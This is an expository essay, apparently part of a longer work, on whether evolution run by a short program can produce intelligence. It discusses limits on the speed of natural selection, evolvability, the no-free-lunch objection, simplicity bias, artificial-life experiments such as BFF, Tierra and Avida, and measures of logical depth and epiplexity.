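Suppose an organism has 100 genetic switches, each with a good and a bad setting, and each good setting slightly raises the number of offspring. The chance that a random organism has all 100 right is one in 2^100, or about one in 10^30. But if we start with a random organism, flip one randomly chosen switch at a time, and keep the change only if it helps, getting all 100 right takes about 450 attempts on average. The first improvement takes about two attempts because about 50 switches are wrong at the start, and the last takes about a hundred because only one is still wrong.

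The result has the same optimisation power either way, 100 bits. But when each improvement becomes the starting point for the next, the improbabilities multiply while the numbers of attempts only add. Yudkowsky uses this point against the creationist argument that shaking a box of atoms would never produce a rabbit. The creationists are right about the box, but evolution combines random mutation with selection, which preserves mutations non-randomly.

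The method works only because getting some of the switches right already helps. If the 100 switches had no effect until all of them were right, like the digits of a combination lock, there would be no improvements to keep, and selection would need about 10^30 attempts, the same as blind guessing.

### How fast selection can work

A population can lose only so many of its young without dying out, which limits how quickly selection can act. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky considers a species in which each couple has 16 children. If the population is stable, two of the 16 go on to reproduce. Selecting one in eight means halving the group three times, which is three bits of selection. He puts the figure for mammals at about one bit per generation, even though many have large families, because the fittest do not always survive.

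Biologists had made similar calculations much earlier. *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (Kimura, 1961) defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance, a measure close to Yudkowsky's optimisation power. When a better version of a gene replaces an older one, carriers of the older one leave fewer descendants. Kimura showed that the rate at which a population gains information is proportional to this loss of fitness. Using a typical value for the loss, he estimated that selection had accumulated about 10^8 bits since the start of the Cambrian period, which he dated to 500 million years ago.

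That averages only a fifth of a bit per year, but the chance of a single random draw matching the total result would be one in a number with about 30 million digits.

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay argued that sex makes selection much faster. In his model, a population that varies only by mutation gains up to about one bit per generation, while one that also mixes the genes of two parents can gain on the order of √G bits, where G is the size of the genome. Mixing helps because it makes the children vary widely. If two parents have 10,000 genetic sites and differ at half of them, each child gets a random half of the differences from each parent, so the number of good variants varies from child to child with a standard deviation of about 35. If only the better half of the children reproduce, they have on average 28 more good variants than their parents had.

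MacKay assumed that each good variant adds the same amount to fitness whatever the other genes are. Critics say this assumption is too unrealistic to apply to any living thing, because genes interact. A variant that helps in one combination of genes may do harm in another, and sex breaks up good combinations as readily as it creates them.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit that does not depend on MacKay's assumption. Their definition of information compares evolution with selection to evolution without it. If selection fixes n letters of DNA, then repeated runs under the same conditions would agree on those letters and differ elsewhere, and the genome contains 2n bits of information, because each letter is one of four. When selection only shifts the odds, they use

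$$D = \sum_u \psi(u)\,\log_2\frac{\psi(u)}{\varphi(u)}$$

where $\psi(u)$ is the probability of outcome $u$ with selection and $\varphi(u)$ its probability without. In an asexual population of N individuals, D can grow by at most N times C per generation, where C measures how unequally the individuals are expected to reproduce. C is zero when all have equal prospects, and one bit when half of them leave all the offspring. With sex, the limit can be twice as high.

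For a large population this limit allows far more than one bit per generation, but strong selection achieves only a small part of that. Suppose one individual in a population of 100 has a useful new variant. By chance alone, the variant would take over the population one time in a hundred. Letting only that individual reproduce makes the takeover certain, which adds 6.6 bits of information. But C is also 6.6 bits, so selection has gained one bit of information per bit of C, when the limit allows 100. Weak selection comes much closer to the limit, because it mostly changes which variant eventually takes over rather than how fast. Hledík and his colleagues say that Kimura and others arrived at stricter limits because they left out chance.

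In one simulation, 40 individuals had 1,000 sites each, and a good variant at any site gave an advantage of about 1%. Selection added less than a tenth of a bit at each site, but 88 bits over all the sites. This required only 0.0012 bits per generation. The amount required never falls to zero, because mutation keeps damaging what selection has achieved.

Yudkowsky's essay then derived a ceiling of 25 megabytes for the information in the human genome. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* reports that a computer simulation contradicted this ceiling, but maintains that there is some limit on evolution's speed. The exact limit matters little for step 3, because even at a tenth of a bit per generation, evolution would accumulate 100 million bits in a billion generations.

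### What selection can learn

Counting bits does not show which abilities selection can produce. In *Evolvability*, Valiant (2009) pointed out that no theory predicted which mechanisms could evolve in populations of realistic size, and he tried to develop one using the mathematics of machine learning.

A bacterium that can sense 50 chemicals has to decide from them when to make a certain enzyme. There is an ideal rule for this decision, and each bacterium's genes encode some rule. Mutation produces a limited number of variants in each generation, and the more often a variant's decisions match the ideal rule, the more offspring it leaves. Valiant calls a class of rules evolvable if a population can get close to any ideal rule in the class without too many generations or individuals. The number needed may grow like the square or cube of the number of chemicals, for example, but not exponentially.

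Valiant proved that rules such as "make the enzyme if lactose, iron and oxygen are all present" are evolvable if every combination of chemicals is equally common. Selection can reach these rules through partly right rules, since partly right rules perform better than mostly wrong ones.

Another class that is not evolvable consists of rules like "make the enzyme if an odd number of the chemicals on this list are present". If a bacterium's list differs from the ideal list by even one chemical, it makes the right decision exactly half the time, no better than a bacterium with a completely wrong list. There are about 10^15 possible lists and, as with the combination lock, only the right one helps.

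A person with a notebook could work out the list from little more than 50 well-recorded cases, because each case gives an equation that narrows down the possibilities. Natural selection cannot do this, because its only feedback is how well each organism did over its whole life. When a bacterium dies, its relatives' DNA contains no record of which decision was the mistake. *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions* describes a result by Vitaly Feldman that makes the comparison exact. The evolvable classes are those that can be learned by repeatedly proposing a rule and finding out roughly how well it performs, which is a weaker method than learning from individual cases.

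An animal with a brain learns from individual cases. A rat that falls ill after eating something new will avoid that food afterwards, without waiting for selection to change its genes. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, argues from thermodynamics that the cost of repairing errors limits how fast information can pass from the environment into the genome, and that evolved mechanisms of learning can get round that limit. So a weak learner like natural selection can produce a stronger one, as step 3 requires. However, nobody has proved that brains are evolvable in Valiant's sense, and the main evidence that selection can produce them is still the fact that brains evolved.

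### Chaitin's evolving programs

Gregory Chaitin, one of the three originators of description length, tried to prove in general that evolution can keep producing new things without limit. In the model in *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity* (Chaitin, 2010), the organism is a computer program that prints a whole number, and a larger number means higher fitness. A mutation is also a program, which takes the organism as input and outputs a changed one. A mutation of n bits has probability 2^-n, so short mutations are more likely than long ones. If the new organism prints a larger number, it replaces the old one.

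The target is the largest number that any program of up to N bits can print. This number grows faster with N than any formula a computer can calculate. Chaitin compared three ways of reaching it (the figures in the last column leave out constants and logarithms):

| Choice of mutations | Mutations needed | For N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, starting afresh each time | about 2^N | 10^30 |
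| Random, keeping improvements | about N^2 | 10,000 |
| Picked by hand in the best order | about N | 100 |

The proof for random mutation works much like the 100 switches. Chaitin uses Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually stops. Anyone who knew the first N binary digits of Ω could compute a number about as large as the target. The organisms in the proof carry an estimate of Ω that is too low, and each mutation raises it by a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. If the new estimate is too high, the new program runs forever and Chaitin discards it. Otherwise the estimate has improved. Someone picking the mutations could try them in order and settle one digit at a time. Random mutation takes longer to produce the right ones, but they are short programs and come up fairly often, so the total number of mutations is about N^2 rather than 2^N.

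But no computer could run this model, because discarding the programs that run forever would require solving the halting problem. Chaitin therefore assumes an oracle, an imaginary device that always answers correctly. He thinks it is fine to use the oracle to compare the fitness of two organisms, but calls it questionable to use it to weed out mutations that never finish. He also notes that the oracle's answers cannot be compressed, and that the organisms' "inspiration" ultimately comes from them. The existence claim is about a short program without an oracle, so the model gives it little direct support.

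The mutations are also unrealistic, because they can analyse the whole organism and rewrite it from scratch, while a real mutation may change one letter of DNA or copy a stretch of it. When Chaitin allowed only small changes of that kind in an earlier model, he could not prove that improvements would accumulate. He describes the theory as at best a sketch.

### The no-free-lunch objection

How well natural selection optimises depends on the fitness landscape, which is the assignment of reproductive success to every possible genotype, with mutation linking neighbours. The landscape is easy to search in the example of the 100 switches and hopeless in that of the combination lock. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods that never test the same point twice perform equally well when averaged over all possible landscapes, with each landscape counted equally. Under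 this result, known as the no-free-lunch theorem, keeping improvements is on average no better than guessing.

Suppose there are three genotypes, and each either lives or dies. That gives eight possible landscapes. Someone who can test two genotypes will find a living one in six of the eight, whichever two they choose, even if they use the first result to pick the second. This is because, across the eight landscapes, knowing whether one genotype lives doesn't help predict whether another does. The same holds across all possible landscapes of any size, so there would be no reason to look for good genotypes near other good ones.

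In his 2002 book *No Free Lunch*, William Dembski, a mathematician and advocate of intelligent design, used this theorem to argue against Darwinian evolution. He argued that evolution can beat chance only on a landscape that suits it. Because almost none do, somebody must have supplied one that does, and with it the information that evolution appears to create. If Dembski is right, natural selection does need further instructions, contrary to step 2.

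The theorem is correct, but it averages over landscapes that a universe like ours would not produce. Genomes of ten letters have about a million possible sequences, so a landscape that lists which ones live is a string of about a million bits. Nearly all such strings are patternless, as Bédard's count showed. If a short program runs a universe, the landscapes in it have short descriptions, consisting of the program and the bits needed to specify where and when to look. If step 1 is true, real landscapes therefore come from a tiny minority, and the average over all possible landscapes is irrelevant.

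A landscape can have a short description and still be impossible for selection to climb, as in "Everything dies unless all 100 switches are on." So the reply also needs evidence that real landscapes have the right kind of pattern, and there is plenty. Many changes to a letter of DNA have no effect, and many others alter a single building block in a protein that still works. A wolf with slightly longer legs runs at a slightly different speed. Every human child carries dozens of mutations that neither parent had, and most children are healthy. On a patternless landscape, each child would in effect be a random draw from all possible genomes, and almost all children would die.

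The objection also proves too much, because it would apply equally to human learning. *Measuring Optimization Power* notes that in a universe of maximum disorder, no-free-lunch theorems rule out thought as well. People learn from experience only because the future resembles the past, yet nobody concludes that someone must have supplied the information to a person who learns to cook.

Whether the structure of the landscape is a hidden input depends on where it comes from. In a computer experiment, the programmer may write the rule that scores the organisms, and can build a lot of help into it. In nature, there is no separately written rule. Small changes tend to have small effects because of how molecules bind and move, which follows from the laws of physics, and the length of those laws was already counted in step 1. Dembski could still ask why the laws are so favourable to evolution. That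 is a reasonable question about physics, but the existence claim requires only that some short program works, not that a typical one does.

Krakauer raises a similar worry, arguing that organisms cannot be more complex than the environment that selects them. A wolf's environment includes deer, forests, parasites and other wolves. A short program can supply all this complexity without listing it, because running the laws produces the deer and the parasites along with the wolf, and each changes the conditions for the others as it evolves.

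Kimura's figure of 10^8 bits does not conflict with a program length of 500 bits, or with Hutter's 160,000, because the figures measure different things. Kimura's measures how unlikely it is that chance alone would match what selection has achieved, while description length measures how much a programmer would have to write. For example, a million coin tosses would almost never all come up heads, but a one-line program can print a million heads.

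### Why mutation tends to produce simple forms

Physics also affects which forms mutation produces. Random changes to DNA produce some shapes more often than others, and there is evidence of a strong bias towards simple ones.

Random mutation is more likely to produce simple forms than complex ones for the same reason that a monkey typing at random is more likely to type a short program for pi than the digits themselves. DNA is more like a set of instructions than a picture of the organism, and a simple form needs fewer instructions. Suppose one molecular shape requires particular letters at ten places in the DNA and another requires them at twenty. The first leaves ten more places free to hold any of the four letters, so about a million (4^10) times as many sequences produce it, and random mutation will produce it far more often.

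In 2018 Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis derived a general version of this for processes that turn an input, such as a DNA sequence, into an output, such as a shape. If the process itself is fairly simple, then the probability that a random input gives the output $x$ obeys approximately

$$P(x) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(x) - b}$$

where $\tilde{K}(x)$ is an estimate of the description length of $x$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the process. Each extra unit of complexity lowers the maximum probability by a constant factor. They found the pattern in the folding of RNA, a relative of DNA whose strands fold back on themselves, and also in systems far from biology, including a model of financial trading.

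In 2022 Iain Johnston, Louis and several colleagues looked for the same bias in living things. They examined clusters of proteins, RNA shapes and a model of genes that control one another, and found that simple and symmetrical forms were much more common in all three. Engineers like symmetry because it makes things easier to repair and modify, but selection cannot plan ahead for repairs. The researchers suggest that symmetry is common largely because it is easy to encode. A ring of identical proteins needs instructions for one protein that sticks to copies of itself, while an irregular cluster needs instructions for several different parts.

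This changes the baseline for measuring optimisation power. A useful symmetrical cluster looks very improbable if we count every possible shape once. Counting every possible DNA sequence once is closer to how mutation samples, and a much larger share of those sequences produce a shape at least as useful, so selection accounts for fewer bits of optimisation.

It is unclear how much this bias towards simple forms helped to produce brains. The formula sets only a maximum on how common a form can be, so some simple forms may still be rare, and a simple form need not be useful. The biological evidence concerns molecules and a small network of genes. A bias that makes rings of identical proteins common might do little to produce an organ that needs many specialised parts to work.

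## Evolution run inside computers

Anyone with a computer can write a small artificial world and watch what evolves in it, whereas nobody can run the laws of physics from the big bang to see whether life appears. These experiments can test whether copying starts by itself under simple rules and whether selection then builds complicated abilities, and biology gives us only one example of each. The results depend heavily on what the designer put in. A rule that solves the hard part of the problem still counts towards the program's length, and perhaps nobody knows how to write the equivalent rule for intelligence.

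### Copying from a random start

Lewontin's three conditions apply only once something is copying itself. To see whether copying could start from random data, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, used a tiny programming language called BFF. It has ten instructions, which move two pointers along a tape of bytes, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, and repeat a loop. A byte can take 256 values, and the other 246 do nothing when the computer reaches them. The experiment works like this:

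1. Fill a "soup" with 131,072 tapes, each containing 64 random bytes.
2. Pick tapes at random in pairs and join each pair end to end.
3. Run each joined tape as a program, which may overwrite any part of itself, and stop it after 8,192 characters if it has not already ended.
4. Cut the tape in half and return both halves to the soup.
5. Change a few bytes at random, then start again from step 2.

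None of these steps scores or rewards the tapes, yet in 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. When such a program comes first in a pair, it writes itself over the second tape. In one example, a short loop copied itself backwards, and the copy still worked because the program was a palindrome.

The researchers detected these takeovers by compressing the soup, since thousands of copies of one program compress far better than random bytes, which barely compress. The compressed size roughly measures description length.

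The copying programs were rarely there from the start. When the researchers stopped the runs after 128 rounds, only 3 in 1,000 showed a takeover. Random mutation was not essential either, since about half the runs produced a takeover with no mutation and a fixed schedule of pairings. This version closely resembles the universe with a pseudo-random seed.

Whether self-copying programs emerge depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and copying programs took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. On a simulated Z80, a real processor, the first copying programs lost out to later ones that used the chip's instruction for copying whole blocks of memory. But in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, no copying programs emerged even after billions of executions. SUBLEQ can express any computation, and a copying program that the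 researchers wrote by hand often took over the soup, so the difficulty was finding one by chance. Their shortest took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language. If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, a random attempt would succeed about once in 10^60 tries.

Agüera y Arcas and his colleagues concluded that copying programs arise mostly because programs rewrite themselves and one another. A follow-up from the same Google team, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, challenges this. They built a detector that runs a program with random partners for five generations and checks whether most of its bytes survive. This let them find the first copying program in a soup rather than wait for a takeover. They then compared the soup with simply drawing programs at random:

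| Source of the programs | Average number tested before one copies itself |
|---|---|
| Tapes running on one another | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the two pointers exactly one tape apart. Random draws from a better mixture of bytes find the first copier sooner than interaction between programs does, but a copier still needs interaction to spread. The team also blocked the soup from assembling long stretches of code out of pieces it had copied before. Copying programs still appeared but did not take over.

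A chance of one in 29 million corresponds to about 25 bits, so specifying a lucky starting tape would add very little to a program's length. But the designers had already supplied a computer that executes any tape, a language in which a copying loop can be only four bytes long, and a rule that gives each tape access to another. The result does not establish whether chemistry on the early Earth was as favourable.

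Small changes to the rules can also prevent copying from starting. *Computational Evolution*, a blog post about repeating the experiment, argues that the first tape in a pair has an unfair advantage. Its author let each tape go first once per round, and copying programs still emerged. But they did not emerge when execution started at a random point on the tape, or when the two tapes took turns executing instructions.

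### Parasites in Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray started with a program that could already copy itself, rather than studying how copying begins. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, his simulated computer in which programs compete for memory and processor time. He wrote one ancestor, 80 instructions long, that finds its own beginning and end, works out its length, requests a block of memory and copies itself there. He gave it no other abilities. Within about 400,000 executed instructions, its descendants numbered about 375 and nearly filled the memory. From then on, a routine called the reaper removed programs to make room for new ones.

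Ray did a lot to make his simulated world suitable for evolution. In ordinary machine code, almost any random change breaks a program, so he designed a language with only 32 instructions. Jumps in this language use a short pattern instead of a numerical address and go to the nearest matching pattern, much as one molecule binds to another that fits it. Programs could read and run one another's code but could not overwrite it. Errors in copying and execution supplied variation.

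The programs that evolved surprised him. The ancestor has one pattern marking the start of its copying routine and another marking its own end. A single-bit mutation turns the first pattern into the second. A program with this mutation identifies the start of the copying routine as its own end, so it measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those. Its offspring have no copying routine, but when they search for one, they may find and run a neighbour's. They can therefore reproduce only near a host. Being short gives these parasites an advantage as long as hosts are common.

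Some hosts then evolved resistance, and some parasites evolved a way around it. Other programs made any parasite that ran their code use its processor time to copy them instead, which drove the parasites to extinction. The descendants of these programs shrank to 61 instructions and could reproduce only next to others of their kind. This left them open to 27-instruction cheats, which settled between neighbours and intercepted jumps from one program's code to another's.

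Ray had not written rules for any of these relationships. Tierra therefore shows selection working without a goal, and organisms changing the conditions in which others evolve. This supports the earlier reply to Krakauer's worry about complex environments.

But much of the evolution made programs better at copying themselves. The University of Delaware's Messenger reports that the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. The longest runs in Ray's paper, of up to 2.86 billion executed instructions, had long quiet periods. Programs around 80 instructions long dominated for 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions before programs 400 to 800 instructions long abruptly replaced them. Ray never saw substantially larger programs replace those in these runs.

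### Building a hard function in Avida

In a later system called Avida, programs can earn extra processor time by performing logic operations. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how a complicated ability evolves. Each population started with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program. Fifteen of the instructions copied the program, and the other 35 did nothing.

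The hardest of the nine logic functions was EQU, which compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. The language has only one logic instruction, NAND, which outputs a 0 when both inputs are 1 and a 1 otherwise. Computing EQU takes at least five NAND operations, in the right order and with the right inputs. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions. Performing EQU multiplied a program's supply of processor time by 32, while the simpler functions multiplied it by 2, 4, 8 or 16.

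EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When the researchers removed the rewards for simpler functions, it evolved in none of 50, even though these populations tried more different genotypes on average, about 21 million against 12 million. The contrast resembles the one between the 100 switches and the combination lock. There are about 10^70 possible programs of 50 instructions, so 12 million attempts are enough only if partial progress is rewarded.

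No particular intermediate function was necessary for EQU to evolve. The researchers also tested 36 environments in which one or two of the simpler functions earned no reward, with ten populations in each. EQU evolved at least once in every environment, and in 124 of the 360 populations.

They could also trace each successful program back to its ancestor. In one population, EQU appeared after 111 steps in which an offspring differed from its parent. The first program to perform it had 60 instructions, and replacing any one of 35 of them destroyed the ability. The program had evolved gradually, although someone who saw only the finished version might conclude that it could not have. Of those 35 instructions, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions, and all but one of the parts that the ancestor lacked were in place before EQU worked.

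The mutation just before EQU in this lineage was harmful. It disabled one of the simplest functions and cut fitness by more than half, and only two individuals ever had that genotype. One of their descendants then acquired the mutation that completed EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU stopped working. A method that kept only improvements would have missed this route, but it was possible under natural selection because a poor variant can survive for a while before its competitors replace it.

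Lenski and his colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediates, which is a good answer for biology. For the argument from evolution, the reward table is a further input. It is short, listing only nine functions and how much each is worth, but someone has to know what to put in it. The designers knew that all nine functions could be built from the same instruction and could rank them by difficulty. Nobody has a similar list of steps that leads from copying to general intelligence.

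### Wolfram's growing patterns

In 2024 Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the founder of a software company, asked how little is needed for step-by-step improvement to work. The Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* describes his model, which uses cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. With three colours, the rule has to cover 27 cases. Wolfram held one of these constant, which leaves 26.

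In Wolfram's model, the rule acts as the genes, and the pattern that grows from a single coloured cell acts as the body. Wolfram started with a rule under which every pattern dies immediately, and changed one randomly chosen case of the rule at a time. He kept a change if the pattern then lasted at least as long as before, unless it went on forever. Different sequences of mutations led to elaborate patterns that lasted 107, 162 and 723 steps.

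Mutations that had no visible effect were essential. In one long-lived pattern, only 18 of the rule's 26 cases ever came up, so the other eight could be filled in any of 6,561 (3^8) ways without changing the pattern. A lineage can drift among these rules until one further change produces something better. Progress therefore came in sudden jumps after long periods without improvement, but across 100 sequences of mutations, the process did not seem to get permanently stuck.

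In a smaller version, Wolfram could compare evolution with a complete search of all 524,288 symmetrical rules of one two-colour type. He found 77 different patterns that eventually die out. Mutation and selection could reach all but two of them, because every route to those two passes through rules that selection rejects. This landscape was easy to search even though nobody had designed it to be, which is further evidence against treating real landscapes as random draws from all possible ones. But the longest-lived of the 77 patterns lasted 65 steps, so evolution could not improve on that.

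Wolfram supplied both the goal, a long but finite life, and the procedure that selects for it. His patterns do not reproduce or compete, because a program outside their world copies and evaluates them. The model is therefore evidence about how selection improves patterns, but not about whether selection would arise unaided.

### Conway's Game of Life

John Conway's Game of Life, the best-known cellular automaton, runs on a square grid of live and dead cells. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Some people claim that a large enough grid with a random starting pattern would eventually contain organisms that reproduce and evolve.

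This is very plausible for an infinite grid, because the rules can support any computation. A pattern could act as a computer running Tierra, and a random infinite grid contains every finite pattern somewhere, including that one surrounded by as much empty space as we like. But this is as trivial as the counting program that eventually writes out a film of our universe, because the random start already contains the computer and the program it runs.

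No experiment appears to have shown the more interesting claim, that copying patterns would arise and spread in the debris of an ordinary random grid. Random grids of practical size usually settle into scattered blocks and blinking lines. A copying pattern would have to arise by chance, survive collisions with this debris, and perhaps clear it away to make room for its offspring. The SUBLEQ result suggests that the size of the smallest copier would be decisive. For example, if a copier needed 1,000 particular cells to be right, and each had an even chance, the probability of finding it at a given place on the grid would be about one in 10^301.

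### The plateau

None of these worlds has produced intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They also tend to stop producing new kinds of complexity. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish writes that Tierra and Avida yield a rich variety of organisms at first but "ultimately peter out", while life on Earth has kept producing new forms for about four billion years.

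Standish measured this in a Tierra run of six billion instructions. He treated two programs as equivalent if they interacted with other programs in the same way. If a program has many equivalents, most of its instructions could be different without changing its behaviour, so its complexity is low. The programs grew from 80 instructions to as many as 526, but their complexity did not rise, because most of the extra length was padding. The ancestor had a complexity of about 70 instructions, while a program of 397 instructions that appeared more than halfway through the run had a complexity of about 34.

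One explanation is that the runs were too short. Standish said that his was not especially long. In one experiment by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, which used a single long tape of Forth code, robust copying programs generally appeared after about 180 billion instructions, thirty times the length of Standish's whole run. Wolfram's patterns and Ray's programs also changed suddenly after long periods of stability, so a plateau does not prove that nothing more will happen. Even the longest of these runs used a tiny amount of computation compared with most estimates for evolution on Earth.

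The measurements nevertheless give little reason to expect that more time alone would have helped Tierra. They did not show even a slow rise in complexity, and many of the later programs were simpler than the ancestor, as we would expect if programs succeed mainly by copying themselves quickly. Standish later found, in *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, that evolution turned the ancestor into extremely simple organisms when longer programs bore the full disadvantage of their length.

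This points to a second explanation, that the environments were too poor. Tierra's physical world consists of uniform memory and evenly shared processor time. The BFF soup offers even less reason to evolve a mind. *Computational Evolution* points out that predicting another tape's behaviour is useless there, because the best strategy is to overwrite it before it does anything. An animal, by contrast, can gain a lot from predicting where its prey will run.

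Avida supports the second explanation, because richer rewards did lead to more complex programs. But once a population performs all nine logic functions, there are no others to reward unless the designer adds them. Ray tried to avoid this limit by letting programs evolve across the Internet, which supplies complexity that no designer has to write. Standish reports that Ray's team got programs to persist in a multicellular form but did not get the growth in complexity they wanted. A complicated environment is apparently not enough if the organisms can do well while ignoring most of it. *Creativity in Evolution* criticises designers of such worlds for saying a lot about how individuals reproduce but little about how to construct an environment or let individuals interact.

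Competitors are one source of new problems. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) evolved programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share a memory and try to crash one another. Each new program had to beat all the previous winners. Over successive rounds, the programs became better at fighting human-written opponents they had not faced during evolution. But programs from separate runs also came to behave more alike, which suggests the runs were approaching one good general strategy rather than continually producing new ones. The design also slows change, because each new winner makes up a smaller share of the growing list of opponents. A large language model wrote the mutations, so this was not a short program working unaided.

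Other researchers search for better worlds automatically instead of designing them by hand. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, used a model trained on images and captions to evaluate pictures of simulated worlds. One search looked for rules under which each picture differs as much as possible from every earlier one. It found cellular automata that keep producing novelty as the Game of Life does. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds a second model that generates the next target from the pictures. These methods can search far more worlds than a person could, but they select for visual novelty as measured by an image model, and a world could keep producing that without its inhabitants becoming any more capable.

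The third explanation is that the designers have left out some principle. One candidate is recombination, the mixing of genetic material from different organisms, which MacKay argued makes selection much faster. Knierim and colleagues believe that recombination is powerful in biology, but they do not think that joining tapes in BFF models it well. They consider finding a good equivalent for programs an open problem. However, recombination cannot be necessary for every complex ability, because Avida's programs reproduced asexually and still evolved EQU.

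The idea of a missing principle is hard to test, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as open-ended evolution, and some argue that nobody can measure it. The 2024 paper on automated search says that researchers have identified many necessary conditions for it but have yet to realise them. If so, some of what is missing may be engineering rather than an undiscovered idea. The existence claim does not depend on whether a principle is missing, because our universe already satisfies any principle that open-ended evolution requires. Finding one would do more to support the theory claim, because it would give people a short, usable account of what keeps evolution inventive. Like natural selection, though, it might explain little about how minds think.

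## How much computation and luck evolution needed

The claim that a short program can generate intelligence puts no limit on how long the program may have to run or how much luck it may need. We know of only one planet where evolution produced intelligence, so we don't know whether it does so on most planets with life or has done so only once in the universe. Anyone who wants to repeat the process needs to know how much computation it takes and how likely it is to succeed.

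### Logical depth

Description length is a poor measure of the organisation that evolution produces, because a string of coin tosses has a longer description than a genome of the same size. In *Complexity in the Universe*, the physicist Charles Bennett instead recommends logical depth, the time that the shortest or nearly shortest programs that generate an object take to run.

Without the restriction to short programs, every object would be shallow, because a program can always contain a copy of the object and print it. But a monkey typing at random is far more likely to produce a short program that calculates thousands of digits of pi than a program that contains them. Someone who finds those digits on a sheet of paper therefore has overwhelming reason to think they were calculated.

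Bennett's definition makes this exact. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that a randomly typed program outputs $x$ and halts, and $P_t(x)$ the probability that it does so within $t$ steps. Then $x$ is $t$ steps deep, with $b$ bits of confidence, if

$$\frac{P_t(x)}{P(x)} < 2^{-b}$$

With $b = 20$, if a random program outputs $x$, the chance that it finished within $t$ steps is less than one in a million.

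A record of a million coin tosses takes about a million bits to describe, but it is shallow, because a program that just prints a stored copy is about as short as any other that produces it. A perfect crystal has a short description and is also shallow, because a few lines of code can place a handful of atoms and repeat the pattern. A living thing is plausibly deep. Bennett's example is a fossil, whose only credible explanation is a long evolution. Age alone does not make an object deep. An old rock may contain isotopes that reveal when it solidified, but it is shallow if a computer could run through its uneventful history quickly.

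Under Bennett's "slow growth law", a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. He can prove this for logical depth, with some technical slack. For example, a bottle of sterile broth does not turn into bacteria overnight. If the broth starts with one bacterium, it will fill with bacteria, but the depth of the bottle's contents hardly increases, because a single bacterium is already nearly as deep as the bottleful of descendants.

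If the human brain is deep, nobody can produce one quickly from a short description. It takes either a long computation or a starting point that already contains the result. But the brain's depth is a conjecture. Bennett notes that nobody has proved even the second million digits of pi to be deep, since there might be a short, fast program for them. Depth is also a property of a particular object, so the human brain could be deep because of the accidents of its history while some other intelligent thing is shallow. In that case, intelligence could exist without the long computation needed to make people.

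### Structure for observers with limited computing power

Running a closed program adds almost nothing to its description length, but can produce something useful. DeepMind's program AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned to play better than any human by playing against itself. Measured by description length, the trained network contains hardly more information than the rules and the training code.

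Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that this result is odd because description length assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out the best move from the rules whenever it was needed. A player with limited computing power has to know about openings, tactics and the value of a bishop, and learning these takes a lot of computation.

Their measure, epiplexity, starts with a time limit $T$. Among all the programs that can make predictions about some data $X$ within that limit, take the program $P$ that minimises

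$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

The first term is the program's length in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record whatever the program failed to predict. Epiplexity is the length of the best program, so it measures how much structure is worth knowing for an observer with that much time. Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because the best program treats every outcome as equally likely. The output of a good pseudo-random generator has a short description, but it also has almost no epiplexity because no program can detect the pattern within the time limit.

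Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata. They started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained neural networks to predict the last row from the first. The three rules they compared are about equally short and take the same computation to run. Under rule 15, the networks soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. Under rule 30, the last row was effectively random to the networks, and they learned nothing. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly and learned a lot of structure. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel and collide, so a network that has learned how these patterns behave can skip many of the steps.

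In another experiment with rule 54, some networks could work through the steps one at a time, while others had to give the answer directly. With little computation, the networks that answered directly did better, and they learned more structure as they were given more computation. Past a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and needed much less structure, probably because they had learned to apply the rule itself.

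Like a network that must predict an outcome without simulating every step, a wolf cannot simulate physics to find out where a deer will be in ten seconds, so it needs a brain that has learned something about deer. Knowing how deer behave is useful to the wolf, even though that behaviour adds almost nothing to the description length of the universe. Finzi and colleagues similarly remark that a simulation of basic physics might predict natural data from a much shorter program, but would probably take more computation than any physical observer could perform.

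The proven results about epiplexity are much weaker than the measured ones. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, but logarithms grow very slowly. The measurements also depend on how well particular neural networks learn, and none of them involved evolution.

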